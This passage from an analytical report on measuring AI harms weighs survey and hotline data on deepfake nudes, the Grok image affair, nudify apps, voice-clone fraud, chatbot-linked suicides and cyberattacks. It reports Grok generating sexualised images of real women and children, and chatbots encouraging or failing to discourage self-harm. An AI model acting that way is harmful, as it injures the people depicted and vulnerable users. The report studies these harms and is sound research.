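Researchers need to sort the 2026 ads. For each ad on Wesleyan's list, they could record whether it looks real, whether the event it shows happened, and whether its claim about the candidate's position is true. They could then count how many ads resembled the March fake of Talarico and how many resembled the song. For anonymous fakes, platforms would have to keep what they remove, along with the number of people who saw it, and let outsiders examine it after the vote.

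To test the second half of the prediction, researchers would need to ask the same people to judge a mix of genuine and fake recordings every year. If those people rejected more genuine recordings each year without getting better at spotting fakes, trust in evidence would be declining in the way Chesney and Citron feared.

None of this would measure the rarest case, a convincing forgery of a scandal released on the eve of a close vote. Researchers can't ethically stage one in a real election, but they could recruit a large panel of voters in advance and ask them about any fake that appears, within hours and again after they have voted. Slovakia had no such panel in 2023, so people still argue about whether the fake recording of Šimečka affected the election.

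## How much synthetic intimate-image abuse is there, and why did it grow?

Researchers can measure synthetic intimate-image abuse by asking people about it, because many victims know that somebody made a picture of them, whereas few voters can say whether a fake changed their vote. Even so, survey estimates for American teenagers range from 4% to 36%. Most other figures count images, downloads or reports instead of people.

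### Adults in ten countries

The largest survey of adults dates from mid-2023, when nudify apps were only beginning to spread. It covered 16,693 people in Australia, Mexico, South Korea, the United States and six European countries. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports that 8.0% of them said that, since they turned 18, someone had digitally altered an image without their permission to show them "in a nude or sexual way".

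Umbach and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper, by largely the same team and apparently based on the same survey, in which only 1.2% of respondents said someone had made a deepfake nude or sexual image of them. The questions' wording probably explains the difference. The broader question covers a head pasted onto a nude with ordinary software, or a rude picture that friends made for a birthday. To say yes to the narrower one, people had to know what a deepfake was and believe their picture was one.

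For AI-made images in 2023, 8.0% is therefore almost certainly too high. The figure of 1.2% may be somewhat low, since many victims cannot tell how a picture was made. Neither figure covers abuse that happened before the victim turned 18. The researchers also weighted the combined results by population, and nearly half the people in the ten countries are American, so 8.0% describes the United States much better than it describes Denmark.

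### Teenagers in the United States

In November 2025, Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, asked 657 teenagers aged 13 to 17 whether, as far as they knew, anyone had ever used technology to make deepfake nudes of them. Four percent said yes (*Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025*, 2026). The figure was 6% in a 2024 survey for Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025).

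In a sample of 657, 4% is about 26 people. Sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 2.5% and 5.5%, so the fall from 6% may be due to chance. Roughly 21 million Americans are that age, and 4% would be more than 800,000 people.

*Teens in the AI Era* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, provides a rough check on Thorn's figure. It surveyed 1,314 teenagers in autumn 2025. Of these, 44% had seen sexual content that they believed AI had made, and about one in nine of that group, or about 5% of all the teenagers, had seen some that showed themselves. The match with Thorn's figure is partly luck, because the question included pictures in revealing clothing and pictures that teenagers had made of themselves, but left out victims who never saw the fake.

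The rate was far higher in a January 2025 survey of 557 teenagers, in which 36.3% said that somebody had made an AI nude of them without their permission (Steel, 2026, *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*). More than half said they had used a nudify app to make a nude of themselves. Steel regards the victimisation rate as a lower bound because the survey left out images made by adults.

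The survey's 36.3% rate is probably much too high. The survey company showed the consent form to 9,098 parents, and only 967 let their child take part. Parents who already knew of a problem may have been more willing. If none of the other families' children were victims, the overall rate would be 3.9% (36.3% of 967, divided by 9,098). That case is implausible, but it shows how much the refusals could matter.

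The answer scale may have added to the error. It had five options, one meaning "never" and four meaning some degree of yes, so a teenager who clicked at random would count as a victim four times out of five. If the true rate were 4%, about 42% of participants would have to click at random to produce 36.3%. That many is unlikely, because Steel removed people who rushed or failed an attention check. But a smaller number of random answers, together with unusual families, could still explain much of the result. Teenagers who had a parent in the room gave much the same answers as those who were alone, which is also odd.

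The low estimates could also be too high, for a similar reason. If 2% of the teenagers in Thorn's survey said yes as a joke, half of the reported cases would be false. The survey may also have missed real cases, because Thorn recruited children through their parents and could count only victims who knew about the pictures.

| Survey | Teenagers asked | What they said | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2024 | aged 13–17 | somebody made a deepfake nude of them | 6% |
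| Steel, January 2025 | 557 | somebody made an AI nude of them without permission | 36.3% |
| Common Sense Media, autumn 2025 | 1,314 | they had seen AI-made sexual content of themselves | about 5% |
| Thorn, late 2025 | 657 | somebody made deepfake nudes of them | 4% |

Figures for schools are harder to convert into numbers of victims. Common Sense Media cites a Center for Democracy and Technology finding that 12% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. In a school of 1,000, a single image could produce that figure if 120 students heard about it.

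Questions about making the images vary just as much. In Common Sense Media's survey, 8% said they had made AI sexual content, while in Thorn's survey, 2% said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. Only Thorn's figure is about abuse, since Common Sense Media's includes images of invented people and self-portraits.

### Why the surveys find more male victims

In Thorn's latest survey, 5% of boys and 2% of girls reported a deepfake nude. In the ten-country survey, men were also more likely than women to report a digitally altered image (9.4% versus 6.6%). But nearly all the nudify sites Gibson and colleagues examined advertised undressing women, and collections of the images show mostly women and girls.

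Part of the answer may be that girls are less likely to find out that someone has made a fake of them. A boy can share one in a group chat that no girls belong to, and a survey would then miss the girl pictured. Some boys will have received a fake nude of themselves from a stranger demanding money, a kind of blackmail aimed largely at boys. Other pictures are jokes between friends. One Australian man, asked about image-based abuse in general, told Umbach and colleagues, "We're all army boys who were having a laugh."

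Image counts also give more weight to victims who are targeted repeatedly. If someone makes one fake of a boy and fifty of a girl, a survey would count one male and one female victim, but 98% of the images would show the girl. The surveys are good evidence that there are many male victims. But they don't record how many images there were, who saw them or how they affected the victim, so they are poor evidence that boys suffer as much of the abuse as girls.

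### What a British hotline counts

A much-quoted rise comes from a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the number of AI-made videos that its analysts identified at 13 in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Other counts by the same charity, for the same two years, rose far less:

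| What the charity counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | about 265 times as many |
| AI-made images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Reports that contained AI-made material | 193 | 491 | about 2.5 times as many |
| All reports of child sexual abuse material that it confirmed | 291,730 | 312,030 | up 7% |

About one confirmed report in 600 contained AI-made material, based on the number of such reports in The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) and the total in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026).

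If videos rose by more than 3,400 and the combined total by only about 1,000, still images must have fallen, from about 7,000 to fewer than 4,600. Better video generators explain this well. Few tools could make realistic video of a person in 2024, but many could a year later, so some offenders presumably switched. But in the first half of 2026 the charity found 6,310 AI-made images, more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

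The counts also depend on where analysts look, because they search for material themselves as well as following up tips. An analyst who found a single forum with 200 videos would have fifteen times the total for 2024. More searching therefore raises the count even if offenders make no more material.

Greater realism has the opposite effect, because analysts presumably file some AI-made images as photographs. They used to recognise many AI images by an overly polished look, but the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that this no longer worked in 2025. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) adds that analysts often know an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child from earlier abuse.

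The people posting the material in these figures are mostly offenders with a sexual interest in children, rather than pupils who make fakes of each other. The children shown include survivors of abuse whose old pictures were fed into a model, children whose ordinary photos were altered, and children who don't exist. A fake nude in a class chat reaches the charity only if someone reports it, so the rise from 13 to 3,443 does not show that school cases multiplied by 265.

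The charity and Childline, a British counselling service for children, run a helpline that under-18s can ask to remove or block nude pictures of themselves. Reports to this helpline are closer to the school cases. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed that some of the imagery was fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026, roughly double the monthly rate.

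Some of that increase may come from children hearing about the service, which only began asking about fakes in 2025. The reports also include ordinary photo editing and pictures from blackmailers. But the service asked victims the same question in both years, so the reports are better evidence of recent growth than the count of videos.

The helpline's count does not show how many victims there are. The United Kingdom has about 4 million people aged 13 to 17. If 4% of them had been victims, the rate in Thorn's survey, there would be 160,000 victims, and the helpline heard from one for every 400 of them in 2025. Victims often don't tell even their parents. According to Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, 62% of young people who had not been victims said they would tell a parent, but only 34% of victims had.

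### South Korea's school crisis

One warning came in May 2024, when South Korean police announced the arrest of two Seoul National University graduates over sexual deepfakes of dozens of women, some of whom had studied there. In late August, journalists and social media users uncovered Telegram chat rooms that members had organised by school and university. People posted ordinary photos of girls and women they knew, often with their names, and shared fake nudes made from the photos. One channel that offered to make the images automatically had about 220,000 members.

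Volunteers published lists of more than 500 schools that were named in the rooms or that pupils said had victims. Girls checked the lists for their school and took their photos off social media. The president ordered a crackdown.

Nobody knows how many victims there were, and the published figures differ mainly because they measure different things. The education ministry counted 799 students and 31 teachers, but its count excludes most university students, pupils who told only the police, and pupils who told nobody.

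The list of 500 schools had the opposite weakness, because one anonymous message could put a school on it. The channel's 220,000 members were not victims. Some were onlookers or users abroad, and some people may have joined with several accounts.

Raza's "thousands of victims" is plausible, but it is an inference. The 799 students spread over 500 schools average fewer than two per school, and an average of five would bring the total to 2,500. A room that collected pictures from one school could easily have had more than five victims, though some of the listed schools may have had none.

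Police figures show how strongly publicity affects reporting. Police recorded 156 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2021, 180 in 2023, and 297 in the first seven months of 2024, before the lists appeared. By the end of 2024 they had recorded about 1,200 for the year, about three-quarters of them in the last five months. People were reporting images they had just discovered, many of which must have been older, so these figures reflect when victims came forward more than when offenders were active. The rise in the first seven months is better evidence of growing abuse because it came before the publicity.

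If 4% of South Korea's roughly 2.6 million secondary pupils had been victims, as in the American survey, there would have been more than 100,000 victims, and the ministry's figure would cover fewer than one in 100 of them. That is possible, given how few victims contact the British helpline, but South Korea may instead have a lower rate. A survey asking pupils there Thorn's question would show whether it does.

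The ten-country survey suggests that South Korea was unusual before the crisis. In mid-2023, 24.0% of South Korean women reported some form of image-based abuse as adults, involving real or fake images, compared with 13.6% of men. It was the only one of the ten countries where women reported significantly more abuse than men.

### Grok

The largest numbers come from the Grok affair, and researchers used quite different methods to get them. In December 2025, xAI let X users edit pictures with its chatbot, Grok. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how this made abuse easier and more visible. Until then, an abuser had to find a tool, upload a photo, make the fake in private and then post it somewhere. On X, a single reply did all of this, and the result appeared under the woman's own photo, where she and her followers would see it.

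The estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online abuse. It used AI to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted, and found that about 65% were sexualised, which implies 3 million in total. About 100 images in the sample appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000.

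The first estimate used a large enough sample, so its main weakness is the definition. The centre counted images of people in underwear or swimwear without seeing the original photos or the requests. Some showed invented people, some showed users who had asked for a picture of themselves, and some were made from beach photos. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women and found about 1.8 million over nine days. If only a third of those showed real women who had not agreed, that would still be 600,000 images.

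On 14 January, X announced safeguards meant to stop Grok from depicting real people in bikinis and similar clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot by then. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one later that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms.

Grok kept producing these images after the January changes. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with it between 19 February and 27 March by checking its page of replies at random times of day. Grok had made a picture in 51,477 of them. An AI model examined the 50,041 whose images were still available and flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. One of the researchers checked all the flagged conversations by hand and confirmed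 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The share is 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the photo.

So some of the people ISD found still asking in March got what they asked for. The share may also be a little low, because X or the users may have deleted the worst pictures before the researchers could download them. If all 1,436 conversations with missing images had been abusive, the share would be 5.8%.

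The two studies don't show a fall from 65% to 3%, because they measured different things. The centre measured the peak and counted any sexualised picture, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person. They also can't say how many such images Grok made in total, because they don't know how many conversations their sample missed and saw nothing that people made in private.

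The results are more useful for showing who was involved. About 81% of the people in the pictures appeared to be women or girls. The model classed 22.7% as private individuals, but when two researchers checked a sample, it had assigned the right public role only 52% of the time, so the true share could be well above or below 22.7%. Of the 839 users involved, nine accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat users accounted for more than half. The number of images can therefore rise sharply because a few people become more active.

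### Apps in the official stores

In late 2026 two investigations looked at apps that anyone can install on a phone. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, set up two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy, and turned on parental controls for one account of each type. It searched the app stores, downloaded the first 15 apps from each search and tested them on AI-generated photos of women who don't exist. In all, the accounts had access to 135 apps that could undress the woman in a photo or put her into a pornographic video.

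Parental controls made little difference, because both companies base age ratings on developers' own descriptions of their apps. Three days after the group asked for comment, Apple announced stricter rules against apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. Google said it had suspended the apps that broke its rules. Copies already on the test phones kept working.

The group reports that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Almost certainly, most of both came from people who wanted the apps for something else. The group's searches included general terms for photo editors, face swaps and video tools, and it listed any app that could produce a nude, whatever customers normally used it for. Every download of a popular video editor with weak safeguards therefore counts towards the total.

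The revenue supports this reading. The $3.9 billion is more than 100 times Indicator's upper estimate of what 85 nudify websites earn in a year, although the larger figure covers several years and many more apps.

An earlier count in 2026 found 38 apps with 483 million downloads (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight*). The average app on the October list had about three times as many downloads, which suggests that list includes more large, general-purpose apps. The jump from 483 million to 5.5 billion is therefore not evidence that use grew elevenfold. Nobody has measured what share of downloads lead to a fake nude of a real person, but if it were one in 100, 5.5 billion downloads would mean 55 million cases.

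Gangwar also describes an investigation, first reported by Wired, into a network of more than 400 apps and websites from a single group of developers. The apps looked like language tutors, workout coaches or pet photo editors. Once installed, an app contacted a server that controlled whether it showed the harmless version or a hidden deepfake generator. People who arrived from an explicit advertisement seem to have been more likely to get the generator.

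Apple said the apps complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers swapped the content afterwards. If so, a single check before publication cannot catch the swap, and stores would have to test apps again later, reaching them the way a customer does. The 400 include websites and may overlap with the 135, so the two numbers should not be added.

### Why the abuse grew

The abuse has almost certainly grown since 2017, when hardly anyone could make a realistic fake nude of a classmate. The recent trend is less certain. Thorn's two surveys show no rise between 2024 and 2025, while reports to the British helpline roughly doubled in 2026 and the app stores offered plenty of tools for making such images. The surveys may be too small to detect a rise, or the number of images may have grown faster than the number of victims.

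The best-supported explanation for the growth is that tools became cheaper and easier to use. The clearest evidence is that requests to Grok rose and fell within weeks, since few other explanations account for such a fast change.

Weak enforcement helped the images stay up. Fontana and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers reported sexual images on X. X quickly removed the images reported for breach of copyright, but within three weeks it had removed none of those reported as nonconsensual. American law gave platforms a strong reason to act on copyright complaints long before the Take It Down Act did the same for intimate images.

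A law against publishing the images may do less to discourage the people who make them. Fontana and colleagues also cite work by Cuevas and Ribeiro, who followed three forums where users make sexual deepfakes and found that a new US law did not suppress activity there. The law could still deter boys who use an app to make such images, since they are presumably less committed than forum members.

### Effects on victims

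Most large studies of harm cover all image-based abuse, including leaked photos and secret filming. Umbach and colleagues asked victims about the experience that had affected them most. Of those victims, 61.4% reported at least one kind of harm, and 33.4% said the experience had damaged their mental health. Women were 1.7 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health and twice as likely to say the same person had abused them in other ways. Men were more likely to say they were fine with it or found it funny.

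Men and women reported image-based abuse at almost the same rate, but these answers suggest that a threat model that weighted each case by its harm would give more weight to the women's cases.

Victims' reactions varied widely. The survey had no option for "no impact", but victims could describe other effects in their own words, and about three-quarters of the 274 usable answers said there had been none. Others described lasting mistrust, heavier drinking and terror that more people would see the pictures. Nearly a third of all victims had told nobody. Whether victims confronted the person or reported the image, more found each step unhelpful than helpful.

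Most studies that focus on fakes are small, like the interviews by Flynn and colleagues. Steel's review of such work describes victims who avoided social media and who, when they went out, could not stop wondering who had seen the images. Schools can add to the damage. Common Sense Media mentions a Louisiana middle school that expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making AI nudes of her and her friends.

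Teenagers who have never been victims change their behaviour too. In Common Sense Media's survey, 67% were at least somewhat worried that somebody would make a sexual deepfake of them. Of those, 38% had become more careful about what they posted, and 9% (about 6% of all teenagers) had deleted social media accounts. Slightly fewer teenagers said they had seen AI sexual content of themselves.

None of these studies shows how much of a victim's distress the fake caused. A girl who was already being bullied is probably more likely both to become a target and to be depressed. Researchers could separate the effect of the fake from that of earlier bullying by asking the same pupils about their health every year and comparing those who become victims with similar pupils who don't.

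### Figures to set beside other harms

The fairest way to compare synthetic intimate-image abuse with other AI harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, is by the share of people harmed. For intimate-image abuse, that share is probably between 2% and 6% among American teenagers. Steel's 36.3% needs confirmation from a second survey before it is used. The best figure for adults is 1.2%, but it is from 2023 and may be well out of date.

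Crime statistics usually cover a single year, while these surveys asked whether the abuse had ever happened. Nudify tools became widely available in 2023, so most of the cases teenagers reported in late 2025 had probably happened in the previous two and a half years or so. If so, 4% over the whole period is roughly 1.6% of teenagers a year.

The Grok share of about 3% is reliable for the conversations that Fontana and colleagues saw. It can be compared with the share of other abusive requests to the same chatbot, but not with a rate of fraud, because it is a share of conversations. The British helpline's reports are useful for following the trend from year to year. The 5.5 billion downloads and the 265-fold rise in videos shouldn't be used in any comparison, because most of the downloads were for other uses and the rise started from 13 videos.

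## Does the pattern hold for other AI harms?

The contrast between political deepfakes and intimate-image abuse raises the possibility that AI harms generally occur where forecasters are not looking. One pair of cases can't establish that, especially a pair people noticed because the contrast was so striking. A fair test has to include harms that may not fit the pattern.

Voice-clone fraud might fit the pattern, and so might harm to users of companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Cyberattacks probably don't, because security researchers predicted them early and repeatedly. Biological misuse, the use of AI to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen, has drawn many warnings but caused no known disaster.

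| Harm | Forecast | Outcome so far | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone and impersonation fraud | Ranked first among AI crimes in 2019 | Regular losses, a few of them very large | Fair for AI-related fraud as a whole, poor for cloned voices |
| Harm to users of companion chatbots | Missing from the main security forecasts of 2018 and 2019, but named by other researchers | Deaths that led to lawsuits | Good on dangerous replies, weak on what caused the deaths |
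| Cyberattack | A main topic from 2018 on | Attackers commonly use AI | Good on use, poor on how much damage AI adds |
| Biological misuse | Prominent since about 2023 | No publicly known attack in which AI made the difference | Too little to judge |

### Fraud with cloned voices

Forecasters anticipated voice-impersonation fraud. University College London's 2019 ranking of AI crimes put fake audio and video first, and its examples included impersonation of a relative. In the 2018 Oxford report, forecasters also expected people to use synthetic speech for impersonation. Researchers worked on detecting fake voices too, but Raza found no papers on live calls, where much of this fraud takes place.

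The newest American figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The report gives no comparable figure for earlier years, so it can't yet show a trend.

Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to divert a payment, cost $30 million. Distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost just over $5 million, and it isn't clear that AI played a part in all of them.

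No category covers cloned voices alone, since criminals also use AI to write emails and chat messages. The breakdown by type of crime includes only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints. Some undercounting is also very likely, because victims who believe a cloned voice may never learn that it was fake. The FBI argues that many victims must be unaware of AI's role because investment scams of all kinds cost more than $8 billion, but that doesn't follow, since people ran such scams long before AI.

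Arup's loss of $25 million through a fake video call in 2024 is probably the best-known deepfake fraud, but it is a poor guide to the others. It was about five times what Americans reported losing to distress scams in all of 2025, and close to the total for all 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise. Salience bias can therefore distort people's picture of a harm even when forecasters named it correctly. A bank that warned its customers mainly about fake video calls would do little about investment scams, which accounted for most of the reported losses.

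Some of those investment scams use fake videos of celebrities and chief executives. Detectors trained on public figures may help identify these videos, which is a point in favour of the research behind them, even though it did little for the victims of nudify apps.

Fraud harms companies and people of both sexes. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses. Forecasters were quick to see the threat of fraud, which fits the view that they neglected fake nudes because of who the victims were. But the London scoring method also gave points for the criminal's profit, which favours fraud whoever the victim is.

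### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots fit the general claim better. The Oxford report and the London ranking both left them out, mainly because both were about what criminals and other hostile people might do with AI. A lonely teenager can come to harm while talking to a commercial chatbot without anyone attacking him.

Other researchers did see a danger. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in ELIZA, a simple program he had written to imitate a psychotherapist. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind warned that people might rely too much on chatbots that seem human. They also mentioned a test in which a medical chatbot encouraged a fictitious patient to end their life.

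In 2023 Belgian newspapers reported the suicide of a man who had talked with a companion chatbot for weeks. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. More families sued, and the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Families have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one of these cases, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

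*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app company, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. Character.AI settled the cases that families brought against it, but a settlement doesn't establish who was right. Using a chatbot before a suicide also doesn't show that the chatbot contributed. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and chatbots are now so common that thousands of those people would have used one recently even if chatbots had no effect. Transcripts are better evidence because they can show that a chatbot encouraged a particular person, but they can't show what that person would have done otherwise.

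Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to estimate how often chatbots respond badly. They started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that rate to all American chatbot users. They then multiplied the result by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests, which they put at about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of the year.

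By this method, American users had about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The share of conversations with these bad replies fell from 60% to 33%, while the number rose by two-thirds.

These numbers are very rough. OpenAI ran its tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so ordinary ones probably went wrong less often, but companion apps may respond worse than ChatGPT. The researchers' model gives only a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell. Bad replies are also a very indirect measure of deaths.

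The teenagers in the two best-known lawsuits, against Character.AI and OpenAI, were boys, so the low standing of women and girls can't explain why the security forecasts left this harm out. A simpler explanation is that the forecasters chose to study only hostile uses.

### Cyberattack

Both the Oxford report and the British government's 2023 paper gave hacking a prominent place, but the harm was slow to appear. Mengesha and colleagues write that cybersecurity researchers had expected attacks using generative AI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but that there was little concrete evidence of any until early 2024. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool in a large attack on banks, technology companies and government agencies, with little human involvement. By 2026 malware written or improved with AI was common.

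Forecasters were therefore looking in the right place, though nobody knows how much damage AI has added. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate this for large financial firms, using data from the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 in a year, while those at large firms fell from 117 to 50, probably because different organisations had contributed data. No source recorded which attackers had used AI, and the researchers declined to identify a trend, which seems right.

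AI also led to the discovery of many more software flaws in 2026. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November that people had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credited most of the increase to AI and found that attackers still exploited only about 1.4% of all flaws.

That steady percentage is only partly reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws still grows with the total. If attackers exploit 1.4% of 50,000 flaws, they exploit 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. That number doesn't measure harm, because one flaw may expose a single forgotten server and another may expose thousands of companies. Many of the people using AI to find flaws are also trying to fix them.

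### Biological misuse

AI companies and governments have treated biological misuse as one of the most serious risks of AI since about 2023. No publicly known attack has confirmed their concern, but, as with elections, a few years without a rare event provide almost no evidence of how likely it is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1% without AI, and that AI either leaves it there or raises it to 3%. The chance of four years without an attack is 96% if AI has no effect and 89% if it raises the risk. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after four years without an attack, put the probability that AI has no effect at 52%. It would take about 113 years without an attack to make the evidence ten times as likely if AI has no effect as if it raises the risk.

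Biological misuse can't count for or against the general claim until there is better evidence. Supervised trials that compare what people can do in a laboratory with and without an AI model could provide some of it. But these trials measure what AI makes possible, and provide much less evidence about whether anyone will attempt misuse.

### Hindsight and selection

A harm seems predictable once it has happened. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People tended to judge the ending they had heard as the most likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

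Weizenbaum's worry about ELIZA now looks prophetic for the same reason. Fake nudes of classmates likewise now seem predictable from the Oxford group's reasoning about cheaper attacks, but that reasoning also led the group to expect that terrorists might turn self-driving vehicles into weapons. In 2018 a reader could not easily have told which of these harms would become common.

Selection is a separate problem, because people remember the harms that surprised them and forget the ones that happened as predicted. For example, forecasters might stress 20 of 100 possible harms, and eight of those 20 might happen, along with eight of the other 80. The harms they stressed would then be four times as likely to happen as the others (40% against 10%). But someone who collected only the surprises would find eight, half of all the harms that occurred, and might conclude that forecasters look in the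 wrong places.

The London ranking partly avoids both problems, because the organisers fixed their list in 2019. Besides fake audio and video, the participants put five crimes in the most serious group: using driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disrupting systems that AI controls, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Impersonation and tailored phishing are now routine, unlike attacks with driverless vehicles. The ranking's record is mixed, but much better than the general claim implies.

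Participants ranked AI-assisted stalking near the bottom of the list because they thought it could be extremely damaging to its victims but could not operate at scale. They seem to have pictured scale as one criminal with many victims. Nudify apps instead reached a large scale by giving many users the means to harm one or two people each.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, made a broader comparison. They collected the risks that developers describe in model cards, the information pages that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They set these beside 967 risks from 43 research frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. A language model sorted most of the material into seven categories, including these four:

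| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have blind spots for malicious use and misinformation. The gap on malicious use is large for developers but only five percentage points for researchers, which is too small to be much of a blind spot.

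The rest of the comparison counts against the general claim. Developers wrote most about bias and toxic content (44%) and technical failures (37%), which were also the two largest categories of incident, at 27% and 24%. Developers and incidents share the same top five categories, in the same order except that malicious use and misinformation swap places. Researchers mentioned overreliance more than the incidents would suggest, but the incident data ends in January 2025, before most of the chatbot lawsuits, so the researchers may have been early.

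This is an imperfect test of forecasting because developers and researchers wrote many of these documents after the first incidents. Developers copy each other's model cards, and the count includes the copies. The agreement may also be partly due to where the incidents come from.

### How news coverage shapes the incident databases

Most entries in the AI Incident Database begin when a contributor reads a news article and submits it. Editors then check that the article describes a harm or near harm involving AI, and group reports of the same event. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the database had received 5,866 submissions when they wrote, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what a fairly small group of people happens to read.

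The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents automatically. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could have caused harm) and unrelated news. The models write each entry from three articles, chosen partly by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. An article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to create a second entry for the same event.

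Duplicates and general articles can greatly inflate the count. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for chatbots and self-harm in the United States in 2025, they found 77 matching entries. Only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general. They estimated that there were 4 million bad replies that year, nearly all of which no journalist could have known about.

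The monitor can also record a harm when the press has only reported a worry. One entry, OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns*, describes campaign videos as eroding voters' trust and classes the damage as "realized and ongoing". A language model wrote that assessment from news reports, and nobody has yet measured the videos' effect on trust.

A harm has to pass six stages to enter a database. Somebody must notice it, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and tell someone who will report it. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge it relevant. If dramatic, public harms have a 90% chance of passing each stage and private ones have a 50% chance, 53% of the public harms will enter the database, compared with fewer than 2% of the private ones. These chances are invented to show how modest disadvantages at each stage multiply.

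Slow harms are especially likely to go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases, and warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that someone could report. None of the incidents included a child's own account. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) gives a similar warning about harms that build up over months or years.

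Trends in incident counts are no more reliable than the totals. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, says the recent rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The database also took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to a limitation in data collection rather than fewer incidents.

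This affects comparisons like Rao and colleagues' in two ways. First, if forecasters and journalists are drawn to the same dramatic events, forecasts will match the database better than they match the harm people suffer. Second, researchers who worry about slow harms will look mistaken even if they are right, because the database can hardly record those harms. Complaint data and surveys have faults too, but they depend less on what journalists find newsworthy. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for sexual deepfakes, which they consider common enough to detect that way.

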